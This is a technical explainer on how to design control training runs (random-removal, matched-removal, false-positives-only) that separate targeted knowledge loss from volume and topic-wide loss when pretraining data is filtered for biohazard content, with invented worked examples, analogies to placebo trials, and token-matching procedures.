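# Control runs for testing whether a pretraining data filter removes only the knowledge it targets

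## Why a lower hazard score does not show that a filter worked

Pretraining data filtering is a safety measure in which developers remove dangerous text, such as material that would help someone make a biological weapon, before training a language model. They hope the model will never learn the dangerous material but will otherwise be as capable as it would have been without the filter. To find out, they train a model on the filtered text and test it. A control run is another model trained for comparison, on text from which developers removed something different or nothing at all. Without suitable control runs, a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge does not show that the filter worked as intended, because the score could have other causes.

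Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. The model processes a very large collection of text, the corpus, and adjusts its internal parameters to predict each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) from the tokens before it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, from corpora of trillions of tokens. The main argument for keeping knowledge out of the corpus is that it is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

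A hazard filter scores pretraining text for dangerous knowledge and removes whatever scores too high. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter with two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two words from a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and keeps the rest. The second runs the flagged documents through a classifier, a small language model trained on labelled examples to separate hazard-related papers from ordinary biology. For most of the training text, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which were 8.42% of documents.

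The pretraining data for many production models now goes through some filtering of this kind. In its blog post on *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI complained that companies that report filtering don't describe their methods, say how much they remove, or give a precise measure of its effects.

### Checking the classifier and training a model

A quick way to test a filter is to run its classifier on documents already labeled harmful or harmless and count the mistakes. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful. The F1 score combines the two into a single number from 0 to 1.

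A classifier's high F1 score does not guarantee that filtering with it will lower a model's hazard score. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six kinds of classifier at Anthropic. The best, with an F1 score of 0.96, was a large model working from a written description of forbidden content. It needed too much compute to run over a whole corpus, so the team used it as a second check after a classifier that needed less compute, and trained models on what remained. Those models scored slightly higher on the hazard test than models trained with no filter. The team guesses that this happened because a language model had written the labelled documents, which look different from real web text.

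Rathi and Radford (2026) give a more general reason for caution in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. A classifier learns to recognise text that contains the unwanted knowledge, but the developer wants to remove text that builds the unwanted ability. The two overlap only in part, because some passages on the subject teach a model very little, while others help build the ability without containing any of the knowledge. Developers can't measure this mismatch from a set of labelled documents. They can see its effects in a trained model, but Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a failed filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

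### Target, adjacent and general tests

Three kinds of test are useful once the model is trained. Target tests measure the hazardous knowledge. Adjacent tests measure harmless knowledge in the same subject area, such as school genetics when the target is weapons-relevant virology. General tests measure ability in unrelated areas such as law, history or programming.

Published work often uses a simpler split and calls the target domain "forget" and everything else "retain". In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that process protein sequences. They count a filter as successful to the extent that it lowers performance on the forget domain without changing performance on the retain domain. But the retain domain can include both chemistry and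 poetry, and averaging over a large retain set may hide a drop in ordinary biology. Chen and colleagues saw an over-aggressive filter do most of its damage in ordinary biology and chemistry.

Public experiments also test harmless proxy subjects instead of real weapons knowledge. Using a proxy let EleutherAI be fairly transparent about its data and results, because the knowledge it filtered was not unsafe in itself. Rathi and Radford used one because they could not afford models large enough to show any dangerous ability. They removed medicine and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology.

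The usual proxy for weapons-related knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The published version has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions and removed sensitive and export-controlled information, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to, is related to or is part of the dangerous kind. One biology question is about which viral vectors (viruses that researchers use to carry genes into cells) work efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene-therapy student might well need to know. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to put the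 facts together. They do not discuss why a model might score low.

Adjacent and general tests often come from MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* to measure what models learn in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues treat its high-school and college biology questions as adjacent and 53 other subjects as general. They leave virology out of both groups because it overlaps with WMDP. Yet *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a study of how to make trained models refuse hazardous questions, uses the virology section as its adjacent test. Researchers choose where to draw the line between target and adjacent knowledge, and their choice can make a filter look more or less precise. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, drew the line using the topic labels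 of Wikipedia articles.

| Study | Target | Adjacent | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | WMDP biology questions | MMLU high-school and college biology | 53 other MMLU subjects, commonsense and reading tests |
| Chen and colleagues | WMDP | MMLU chemistry and biology | Prose, code, mathematics, MMLU |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical articles and exam questions | Biology articles and MMLU biology | Other sciences and the humanities |
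| Shilov and colleagues | Wikipedia articles on biology | Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment | Articles on culture, geography, history and society |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | No separate test | Non-viral proteins |

### Four explanations for a lower target score

Suppose a developer trains one model on the whole corpus (the unfiltered run) and another on the filtered corpus (the filtered run), and the filtered run scores lower on the target test.

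A model's hazard score may fall because the filter removed the passages that carried the hazardous knowledge. The model never trained on them, so it gets the questions that depend on them wrong. This is targeted loss, and it is usually what people mean when they say that a filter worked.

Filtering also shrinks the corpus, and models trained on less text, or less varied text, tend to do worse in general. The drop in performance from this cause alone is called volume loss. Filters sometimes remove a large share of the corpus. For example, the filter in *DETER* (2026), which targets medicine, removes 20%. Developers can keep the token budget (the total number of tokens a model processes, counting repeats) the same by training on the remaining text more than once, which makes up for the lost quantity but not the lost variety.

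Filters also remove harmless documents by mistake. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* has 98% recall but only 44% precision, so 56 of every 100 documents it flags are harmless. Most of those are probably about biology, because ordinary biology most resembles dangerous biology. The model then has less text on the whole subject, a topic-wide loss. Since WMDP questions also draw on ordinary virology and genetics, this loss can lower the score even if much of the hazardous text is still in the corpus.

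Finally, the hazard score may be lower because the model is weaker overall or because the quality of its training mix changed. Shilov and colleagues raise this possibility for their own alternative to filtering, where a higher loss (prediction error) on the forget set might only reflect "a generally degraded model". A biology filter probably removes journal articles and textbooks at the highest rate, leaving a corpus with proportionally less careful technical writing. O'Brien and colleagues replaced some removed documents with ones their classifier had cleared, to keep the share of science text steady. A changed mix can also improve a model. In the Wikipedia experiment, both filtered models ended up better at general subjects than the unfiltered one because the same amount of computation went into fewer topics.

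On the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. A model that became slightly worse at spotting such patterns would score lower even if it had lost no knowledge of viruses. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues also tested on a subset of 868 questions, which left out those that other models could answer from the options alone.

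These explanations do not exclude one another. A real filter probably produces some of each, and the difficulty is to say how much.

### A filter that removes a tenth of all biology text

In an invented example, a corpus has 500 billion tokens, 25 billion of them about biology. A filter removes 2.5 billion of the biology tokens and no others. The unfiltered run gets 60% of the target questions right, and the filtered run gets 50%.

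The 2.5 billion tokens removed may have included nearly all the hazardous passages, in which case most of the ten-point drop is targeted loss. The filter may instead have caught mainly harmless microbiology, which uses the same vocabulary, and made the model worse at advanced biology of every kind. Or it may have removed the best-written science text and left the model less able to handle technical questions on any subject. The corpus also shrank by half a percent, which probably had only a slight effect, but the experiment doesn't measure it. The developer therefore can't tell how much of the drop came from each of these four causes.

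Steady scores on adjacent and general tests are only weak evidence that a filter spared the harmless part of a subject. School biology, for example, appears in so many documents that a model can still learn it well after a tenth of them are removed. Expert-level target questions may depend on facts that appear in only a few documents, so removing biology documents would lower scores on those questions first. A rule that discarded biology documents at random might also lower the target score and leave the school biology score steady, though the drop would perhaps be smaller.

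The developer has no comparison model trained with an equal amount of different text removed. A small experiment in *Bergson* (2026) shows roughly what such a comparison adds. When the researchers removed the tenth of a fine-tuning dataset (text for extra training after pretraining) that mattered most for biosecurity questions, loss on those questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random tenth.

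### Why the cause matters

A developer concerned only with weapons might not care why the hazard score fell, because a model that cannot answer the hazardous questions is safer whatever the reason.

A filter may lower the hazard score only by removing biology text in general, which means worse answers for the nurses, biology students and vaccine researchers who use the same models. A precise filter would affect them very little. If the tests of adjacent knowledge are too easy to detect the damage, nobody will notice it until after release.

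A good classifier also costs money, because it takes expert labels to build and computing time to run over hundreds of millions of documents. If most of the fall in the hazard score comes from a loss of knowledge across the whole topic, the developer could have got much the same result with a far cruder rule, such as dropping some biology documents at random or leaving out a few journals. The classifier is worth its cost only if it removes targeted knowledge beyond that topic-wide loss.

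A lower hazard score that comes from thinning may not hold in a larger model, because thinning can leave much of the hazardous text in the corpus. Shilov and colleagues warn that larger models learn more from each example, so even a small amount of missed material could give rise to dangerous abilities. A developer who tests a filter on a small model and concludes that it removed specifically the targeted knowledge could be badly wrong about a large model trained on the same data. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

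The same authors note that removing text on whole fields of science seems to build more durable safeguards than removing niche topics. This may be because dangerous facts are scattered across a field and only a broad filter removes them, or because broad filters remove so much biology that any model trained on the remaining text would struggle with a biology exam. Either explanation is consistent with a low target score, so the score can't show which is right.

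## The four runs and what each comparison measures

Developers can separate the possible causes of a lower hazard score by training four models that differ only in which text is missing from their training data. One trains on the whole corpus. For each of the other three, the same number of tokens is removed from a different part of the corpus. The differences between the models' scores show how much of the drop comes from removing the hazardous text and how much would have happened anyway.

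### The four runs

The unfiltered run trains on the whole corpus, and U is its score on whichever test the developer is using. The other runs use the same model size, training settings and token budget.

The random-removal run, with score R, removes as many tokens as the filter does, but at random from the whole corpus, so the mix of subjects stays about the same as in the unfiltered run. The only change is that the model sees less varied text.

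The matched-removal run, with score M, also loses that many tokens, but they all come from harmless text on the same subject as the hazard, and all the hazardous text stays in. For a filter aimed at biological weapons, this run would remove ordinary biology text, preferably close in style and source to what the filter removes.

The filtered run, with score F, omits everything the hazard filter removes. It omits the same amount of text as the matched-removal run, mostly on the same subject, but its omitted text includes hazardous documents.

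O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 550 billion tokens, the same as the unfiltered model, by making slightly more than one pass through the remaining text. The random-removal and matched-removal runs need the same repetition to reach that total.

The invented 500-billion-token corpus from the previous section illustrates what each model trains on. Suppose that 1.2 billion of its 25 billion biology tokens are hazardous, and that the filter removes 2.5 billion tokens, of which 1.1 billion are hazardous and 1.4 billion are harmless ones flagged by mistake.

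| Run | Score | Text removed | Hazardous tokens left | Harmless biology tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | U | None | 1.2 billion | 23.8 billion |
| Random-removal | R | 2.5 billion tokens from anywhere in the corpus | 1.194 billion | 23.7 billion |
| Matched-removal | M | 2.5 billion tokens of harmless biology | 1.2 billion | 21.3 billion |
| Filtered | F | 2.5 billion tokens that the filter flags | 0.1 billion | 22.4 billion |

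### Splitting the fall into three parts

The total fall in a test score after filtering is U − F. Developers can split it by going through the two control runs on the way:

U − F = (U − R) + (R − M) + (M − F)

R and M cancel out, so the three parts always add up to the total.

U − R measures the volume loss. R − M measures the topic-wide loss, which is the extra loss when all the missing tokens come from the hazard's subject. M − F measures the targeted loss, which is the extra loss when the missing tokens are those the filter picked out instead of harmless text on the same subject.

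A higher number is worse on some tests, such as Rathi and Radford's measurements of prediction error on medical and biology articles. For these tests, the developer reverses each subtraction so that a positive difference still means worse performance.

Suppose the four models trained on the invented corpus get a new set of invented scores, in percent:

| Test | U | R | M | F | Volume loss | Topic-wide loss | Targeted loss | Total fall |
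|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 44 | 43.5 | 41 | 33 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 8 | 11 |
| Adjacent | 60 | 59.6 | 55 | 57 | 0.4 | 4.6 | −2 | 3 |
| General | 50 | 49.8 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

On the target test, 8 of the 11 points are targeted loss. A developer with only the unfiltered and filtered runs would have counted all 11 as targeted loss. Adding the random-removal run would have lowered that estimate only to 10.5, because removing a random half percent of the corpus has very little effect. The matched-removal run lowers it by a further 2.5 points, to 8, because any cut of that size to biology would have caused that additional loss.

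The targeted loss on the adjacent test is negative because the filtered model scores higher on ordinary biology than the matched-removal model. The matched-removal run lost 2.5 billion tokens of harmless biology, while the filtered run lost only 1.4 billion, because the rest of what the filter removed was hazardous text that teaches little school biology. The negative loss is therefore a good sign for the filter's precision, though the filtered model still scores 3 points below the unfiltered one. A developer should also check that the matched text was comparable to what the filter removed. If the matched text contained far more textbooks, the matched-removal model would do badly on school biology for that reason alone.

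The differences on the general test are all tiny. Two training runs on identical data could easily differ by as much, so interpreting these differences requires error bars.

### Reading the pattern of results

Developers can often see what happened from which runs fall, before doing any subtraction.

| Pattern | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Target test: only F falls | Targeted loss. The filter removed text that the model needed for these questions and could not make up for elsewhere. |
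| Target test: M and F fall equally, R does not | Topic-wide loss. Removing the same amount of harmless text on the subject would have lowered the score just as much. |
| Target test: R, M and F all fall by about the same amount | Volume loss. Any removal of that size would have done it. |
| Target test: no run falls | The filter missed too much hazardous text, the model learned the same things from other text, or the test cannot detect the change. |
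| Adjacent test: M falls further than F | The filter spared more of the harmless subject than a cut of equal size would have. |
| General tests: only F falls | The filter removed something useful well beyond the subject, and the matched text did not have it. |

When the scores of M and F fall equally, the developer should check how close they are to random guessing, because two models near that level may score the same even if one lost far more knowledge. If both scores are still clearly above random guessing, the classifier did no better on this test than a cruder rule would have.

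If only F does worse on general tests, the fault is probably in which text the filter removed. Losing text on the subject can't be the cause, because the matched-removal run (M) lost just as many tokens on it. The filter may, for example, have removed careful technical writing that the model also needs for law or mathematics. If the text removed from M had come from the same kinds of sources, M would probably have done worse too, and the damage would have looked like the effect of removing text on the topic in general.

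The invented example combines two of these patterns. On the target test, M's score falls a little and F's falls much further, so there is both topic-wide and targeted loss, and the subtraction gives the size of each.

### Placebo arms and remove-and-retrain tests

Drug trials use the same kind of subtraction. Some patients get better without treatment, and some feel better because they expect to, so improvement after taking a drug is not all due to the drug. The English physician John Haygarth ran an early test of this on "tractors", metal instruments sold as a cure. Haygarth (1800) reported in *Of the imagination, as a cause and as a cure* that wooden copies gave the same results. Like the matched-removal run, the wooden copies kept everything about the treatment except the part that was supposed to work.

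A sham treatment also needs a comparison with no treatment at all. Beecher's *The Powerful Placebo* (1955) pooled 15 studies with 1,082 patients and estimated that about 35% got satisfactory relief from a placebo. That figure includes any patients who would have recovered anyway. *The powerful placebo effect* (1997) reanalyzed the same studies and found no evidence of a placebo effect in any of them. Similarly, a developer with matched-removal and filtered runs but no unfiltered run can measure the targeted loss, but not how much either removal reduced the model's ability.

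*Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) analyses 37 trials that had an untreated group, a placebo group and a treated group. Patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations with no treatment, 0.44 with a placebo and 1.01 with the treatment. So about 24% of the improvement in treated patients was spontaneous, 20% came from the placebo effect and 56% came from the treatment. The three losses in a filtering experiment are calculated by subtracting in the same way, with one more control group.

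In machine learning, the idea of removing something, retraining and comparing with random removal comes partly from interpretability research, which tries to explain models' outputs. Some interpretability methods rank the pixels of an image by how much they matter to a classifier. Researchers used to check a ranking by blanking out the top pixels and seeing how far accuracy dropped. But accuracy may drop just because the classifier has never seen images with blanked pixels.

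Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, blanked the pixels that each method ranked as most important in both the training and test images, then trained five new classifiers from scratch for each condition. As a control, they did the same with random pixels. With 90% of pixels blanked at random, the retrained classifiers got 63.5% of images right, compared with 76.7% on intact images. Without retraining, accuracy on the blanked images was 0.5%. Three common ranking methods seemed to work without retraining, but after retraining, removing their top-ranked pixels lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones.

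Research on data valuation, which estimates how much each training example is worth, uses a similar test. In *Data Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) removed training examples one at a time, starting with the most valuable, and trained a new model after each removal to see how fast accuracy fell. *OpenDataVal* (2023), a benchmark for these methods, includes random removal as a baseline. One method, Data-OOB, often did worse than this baseline, although it was good at finding low-quality examples. A hazard classifier with a high F1 score could also do worse than random removal.

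Language research uses this design too. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) trained small models on a corpus of 100 million words to study how they learn a rare English phrase pattern, as in "a beautiful five days". Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% of test items right. Models trained without the 2,448 examples the researchers had detected got 47%, still well above chance, which was about 6%. Performance dropped further when the researchers also removed related, more common patterns, such as "a few days is". To test whether this further drop came simply from losing data, they trained other models with the related patterns left in and an equal amount of other text removed. Those models did almost as well as models that had lost only the rare pattern. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that every model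 trained on the same number of tokens.

The closest published design to the four runs is probably in *Where's the Indirect Evidence* (2026), by Dai, Zhou and colleagues. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they used a mathematical estimate of influence to find the 60,000 training sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus) that did most to teach the pattern without containing it. They removed these sentences, retrained the model from scratch, and did the same with two control groups of equal size: random sentences of similar length and word frequency, and sentences that shared vocabulary with the test questions. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing the random ones, and also lowered it more than removing the sentences with shared vocabulary.

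They also tried removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern, for the five patterns that had enough of them. This hurt less than removing the indirect evidence, likely in part because many other examples of the pattern stayed in the corpus. A hazard filter that leaves part of its target behind may have the same problem.

### Why the three parts overlap

The three losses always add up to the total fall because of how the equation is built, so this doesn't show that the fall has three separate causes of those sizes. Each loss comes from comparing two runs, which differ in more ways than the loss's name suggests.

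Random removal also takes some of the hazardous text. In the invented corpus it takes half a percent, or 6 million of the 1.2 billion hazardous tokens. If the filter removed 20% of the corpus, as the one in *DETER* does, the random-removal run would lose about 20% of the hazardous text. Part of the volume loss would then be loss of hazardous knowledge. That part would probably be small, because a model that still sees four-fifths of the hazardous text should learn most of what is in it, except facts that appear in only one or two documents. *DETER* notes that error on medical text falls fast when even a few medical documents get past the filter.

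The targeted loss also combines two differences. The filtered run lost 1.1 billion hazardous tokens that the matched-removal run kept, but the matched-removal run lost 1.1 billion more tokens of harmless biology. If ordinary biology helps with the target questions, the two effects partly cancel, and the targeted loss understates how much the hazardous text contributed. In the example, removing 2.5 billion tokens of harmless biology lowered the score by 2.5 points more than random removal did. At that rate, removing the extra 1.1 billion lowered the matched-removal model's score by about 1.1 points, so removing the hazardous text would account for roughly 9 points of the fall rather than 8.

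Even with perfectly chosen controls, the value of one piece of text depends on what else is in the corpus. Suppose a dangerous fact appears only in one hazardous paper and one harmless-looking review article. The model can still learn the fact if either document is removed, but not if both are, so the loss can't be attributed to one removal or the other. Hooker and colleagues found the same problem with redundant inputs in an artificial dataset, where accuracy may not drop until all the copies are gone. They suggest removing progressively more inputs and watching for a sudden drop in accuracy.

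The simplest way to value a training example is to remove it and measure how much performance drops, but the result depends on the rest of the data. Ghorbani and Zou account for this with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that takes a weighted average of what the example adds to every possible subset of the other examples. Computing it exactly for a whole corpus would take far too many training runs, so they approximate it.

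Removing text can change what a model learns from the text that stays. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained models on text containing email addresses, then retrained them with some of the addresses removed. The retrained models memorised other addresses that the originals had not. The experiment used fine-tuning and tested exact memorisation, so it is weak evidence of how large such effects would be in a filtered pretraining corpus.

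Large removals also change how often words appear and shift the overall mix of text, as *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) points out, and either change could affect a score. The paper also notes that if changing the data changes the model's behaviour, the data was a cause of that behaviour but not necessarily the only one. A large targeted loss therefore shows that the filter's choice of text mattered, but not that the hazardous documents were the model's only source of the knowledge.

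Medical researchers have argued about the same problem. Splitting a treatment's effect by subtraction assumes that the drug effect, the placebo effect and natural recovery add together, but some researchers think they influence each other. Saueressig, Pedder and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual effects*, recommend keeping the additive model unless there is real evidence against it and the error would cause trouble in the analysis. That seems a sensible default for filtering too. The three losses are useful estimates if developers treat them as comparisons between particular runs. They are least reliable when the filter removes a large share of the data or when a few documents contain most of the knowledge.

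### Removing only the filter's mistakes

A fifth run can separate the two kinds of text that a filter removes. Developers remove only the false positives, the harmless documents that the filter flagged, and keep the hazardous ones. This run's score is P.

U − P is then the drop in score caused by the filter's mistakes, and P − F is the effect of also removing the hazardous text. Suppose that in the invented example P scores 42.3 on the target test and 57.2 on the adjacent test. On the target test, the mistakes account for 1.7 points of the drop and removing the hazardous text accounts for the other 9.3. On the adjacent test, the mistakes account for 2.8 of the 3 points. The developer would learn that a more precise classifier could prevent almost all the damage to ordinary biology while keeping most of the drop on the target test.

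The matched-removal run tests whether removing an equal amount of text on the subject would have lowered the hazard score as much as the filter did. It can't measure how much of the filter's effect, good and bad, comes from its mistakes, but the false-positives-only run can. The false-positives-only run is a more precise comparison because the filter has already picked out the harmless documents that look most like its target, so nobody has to decide which ones those are.

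In the example, the false-positives-only run also removes less data than the filtered run (1.4 billion tokens versus 2.5 billion), so P − F includes a small effect from the difference in volume. A developer can correct for this by removing another 1.1 billion tokens at random from the rest of the corpus in the false-positives-only run.

It is hard to find out which flagged documents are harmless. Nobody can read millions of them, so developers need a second check that is more accurate but takes more compute. O'Brien and colleagues had something like this for the last 50 billion tokens of training, where they added more instructional and specialist text. Their blocklist alone flagged 9.36% of the documents in that stage. A classifier then checked the flagged documents and cleared nearly half of them, leaving 4.96% to remove. A model trained on all documents except the cleared ones would be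 a false-positives-only run for the blocklist at that stage.

Such a run depends on the second check being right. If the classifier clears documents that do help build the hazardous ability, P's score on the target test will fall, and the developer will wrongly count the removal of those documents as a mistake. That could easily happen with borderline documents, such as a review of virus engineering methods that contains no dangerous instructions.

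Checking whole documents also misses harmless passages inside hazardous ones. Rathi and Radford addressed this by filtering single tokens. They trained 521-million-parameter models after removing 3% to 50% of all tokens, either as whole documents or one token at a time. For the same loss of medical ability, removing single tokens reduced biology ability less than removing whole documents. A document filter can therefore cause collateral damage even when it labels every document correctly. A false-positives-only run based on document labels would miss that damage, which would then be wrongly attributed to removing the hazard.

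## Matching the token count and building the random-removal run

Removing text leaves fewer tokens to train on, and the developer has to decide how to handle the shortfall before building any control. The developer can train the model for fewer steps, repeat some of the remaining text, or add new text, either from a larger pool of similar text or from harmless text on the hazard's subject. The random-removal, matched-removal and filtered runs should all handle the shortfall the same way. The choice also determines what U − R, the difference between the unfiltered and random-removal scores, measures.

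### Four ways to deal with the missing tokens

The simplest option is to train for less time. If the filter removes 8% of the tokens, the model makes one pass through the other 92% and stops. It trains on less text and less varied text, and it makes 8% fewer updates to its parameters. U − R then measures the whole effect of a smaller training run. Developers normally lower the learning rate (the size of each update) towards zero over the course of training, so they need to plan that decline for the shorter run. If they kept the old schedule, training would end while the learning rate was still too high, and the model would do worse for a reason unrelated to the missing text.

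Repetition keeps the token budget the same, so the model loses only variety. Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the effect in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* by training models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text for 1 to 16 passes and comparing each with models trained on fresh text. On a second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. In a test closer to a filtering experiment, half of the training budget came from text that the model saw twice. For models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, this raised the loss by at most 0.004 bits per byte.

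Most filtering studies report loss in nats per token. The loss on one token, in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. At about four bytes per token, 0.004 bits per byte is roughly 0.01 nats per token.

The arrangement of the repeats also affects the loss. When Chai and Xiong showed a model the same block of text several times in a row, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when the repeats were a full pass apart. Shuffling the order of the blocks within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte. Spreading the repeats over many documents was slightly better than repeating a few documents many times.

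A refill from a larger pool replaces the missing tokens with fresh text of the same general kind. This works well for the filtered run, but it turns the random-removal run into a second unfiltered run. Suppose a developer draws a corpus of 500 billion tokens at random from a pool of 5 trillion, removes 10% of it at random, and draws 50 billion new tokens at random from the rest of the pool. The result is another random sample of 500 billion tokens from the same pool. The random-removal run's expected volume loss is therefore zero, and any gap between U and R comes from run-to-run variation, such as which documents happened to be in each sample.

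That variation is useful to know, but a developer who reports "no volume loss" from this design has only confirmed an assumption. The two runs are equivalent only if the original corpus was a random sample of the pool. If the original corpus held the best documents in the pool and the refill holds the next best, U − R measures the difference in quality.

This kind of refill changes the filtered run, which gets less text on the hazard's subject and more of everything else. *DETER* probably shows the effect. Its models needed about 2 billion to 21 billion training tokens each, and their source, an educational web corpus called FineWeb-Edu, is much larger. After filtering out the most medical 20% of the tokens, the researchers trained for as many steps as they had for the unfiltered model. At all four model sizes, the filtered model's loss on ordinary text was 0.02 to 0.03 nats lower than the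 unfiltered model's, probably because it had seen more ordinary text in the same number of steps.

Refilling with harmless text on the same subject, as O'Brien and colleagues did in part of one training run, keeps the subject's share of the corpus steady and so hides some or all of the topic-wide loss. It also makes the random-removal run hard to interpret. In the invented corpus with 25 billion biology tokens, randomly removing 2.5 billion tokens takes out only about 0.1 billion tokens of biology. Adding 2.5 billion tokens of harmless biology would then leave the random-removal run with about 27.4 billion, almost 10% more than the unfiltered run, and it might even score higher on the target test. A developer who refills this way should compare the filtered run directly with the unfiltered run.

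| What happens to the gap | Tokens processed | Variety of text | What U − R measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter training | Fewer | Less | The effect of a smaller training run |
| Repetition | Same | Less | The effect of less varied text |
| Refill from the same pool | Same | Same | Run-to-run variation |
| Refill with harmless text on the subject | Same | About the same | The effect of extra text on the subject |

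Repetition probably suits most filtering experiments, since it keeps the computation equal and U − R meaningful. Shorter training makes more sense if the developer plans to train the final model for less time after filtering. Refilling from a pool is best when the pool is large enough that the final model would never run short of text.

### Counting masked tokens

Filters that work on single tokens don't have to delete anything. Rathi and Radford tried two methods. In loss masking, the model reads the flagged tokens as context, but training skips the loss on them, so the model never learns to predict them. Removal also skips the loss, but replaces each flagged token with a special placeholder so the model can't read the original.

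In both methods the model processes as many tokens as before but learns to predict fewer of them. If a filter masks 10% of the tokens in a run of 100 billion, the model processes 100 billion tokens and learns from 90 billion. A document filter with repetition, on the same token budget, learns from all 100 billion. A comparison of the two therefore mixes the effect of what each one removed with a 10% difference in the number of tokens learned from. Chai and Xiong count only the tokens that a model is trained to predict, and this is the better count to match when one of the runs uses masking. The masked run would have to process about 111 billion tokens to reach 100 billion predictions.

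*DETER* instead matches token filtering to its own method by loss on ordinary text. It masks 15% of tokens in the filtering run because, at the smallest model size, this gave about the same loss as its own method. That is fair for comparing two methods that reduce general ability equally, but it can't show the volume loss, because the researchers chose the settings to make the general losses equal.

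A random control for a token filter should mask the same number of tokens, in stretches of about the same length, and treat them the same way. Matching the length matters most for the placeholder method, because hiding ten scattered tokens damages the context in ten places in a document, while hiding a ten-token passage damages it in only one. A control with scattered placeholders would overstate the volume loss and make the filter look more precise than it is.

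### Building the random-removal run

The steps below are for a document filter with repetition. Most of them also apply to the other designs.

1. Count the tokens that the filter removed, using the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) as in training. A share of documents is a poor substitute. The 8.42% that O'Brien and colleagues report is a share of documents, and a blocklist that needs two matching words probably flags long documents more often than short ones. If flagged documents were twice as long as average, the same filter would remove about 17% of the tokens.

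2. Sample in the units that the filter uses. If it removes whole documents, remove whole documents at random. If it cuts out passages, cut random passages of similar length from inside documents.

3. Match the removed share in each training stage. The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used flagged a slightly larger share of documents in the last stage of training than in the main one. One random draw from the whole corpus would get both shares slightly wrong, and a filter that mostly affected the last stage would make the error much bigger.

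4. Match the removed share in each source only when the source has little to do with the hazard's subject. It makes sense to keep the balance between, say, forum posts and news. But if the filter takes 30% of the medical journals and 1% of everything else, copying those shares would thin out medicine in the random-removal run, and U − R would include some of the topic-wide loss.

5. Reproduce the length distribution. Sort documents into bands by length and remove as many tokens from each band as the filter did. Otherwise the control might lose thousands of short web pages while the filtered run loses long articles.

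6. Repeat as much text as the filtered run does, spread over as many documents, and keep each repeat far from the original.

7. Start from the same initial parameters as the other runs and keep the remaining documents in the same order. Putting the repeated text into the places that the removed documents left keeps everything else at its original step in training.

8. Draw more than one random set. A single draw may happen to take out an important document or leave too many of them in.

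The developer can easily do most of this by reusing the filter's code. The developer shuffles the classifier's scores among documents of similar length within each stage, then removes the documents with the highest shuffled scores until the token count matches. The control then passes through the same steps as the filtered run, so a bug in those steps should affect both.

Duplicate documents get almost the same score, so the filter removes every copy, while random removal usually leaves some behind. The random-removal run then loses less variety than the filtered run for the same number of tokens removed. Removing duplicates from the corpus beforehand, as O'Brien and colleagues did, mostly avoids this.

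The developer should also check what share of the hazardous text the random draw removed. It should be close to the share removed from the whole corpus. If the draw happened to remove twice that share, R will be too low on the target test.

Several draws are needed partly because single runs vary in what they learn. Borkar and colleagues repeated each of their fine-tuning experiments five times with fresh randomness, and concluded that chance may affect which email addresses a model memorises more than researchers had thought. A target test with many questions that each depend on a few documents would have the same problem. Ideally, the developer varies the random set and the initial parameters separately to measure the effect of each. A developer with a small budget can change both at once and treat the spread as the total noise.

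### Estimating the volume loss from a scaling law

Developers can estimate the volume loss before they train anything. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, and researchers often call it the Chinchilla law, after a model in the same paper:

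L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. As Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain, E is the loss that remains however much the model and data grow, the second term is the cost of a model that is too small, and the third is the cost of too little data. Only the third term changes when a developer removes text, so removing a share s of the tokens raises the predicted loss by

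B/((1 − s)D)^β − B/D^β

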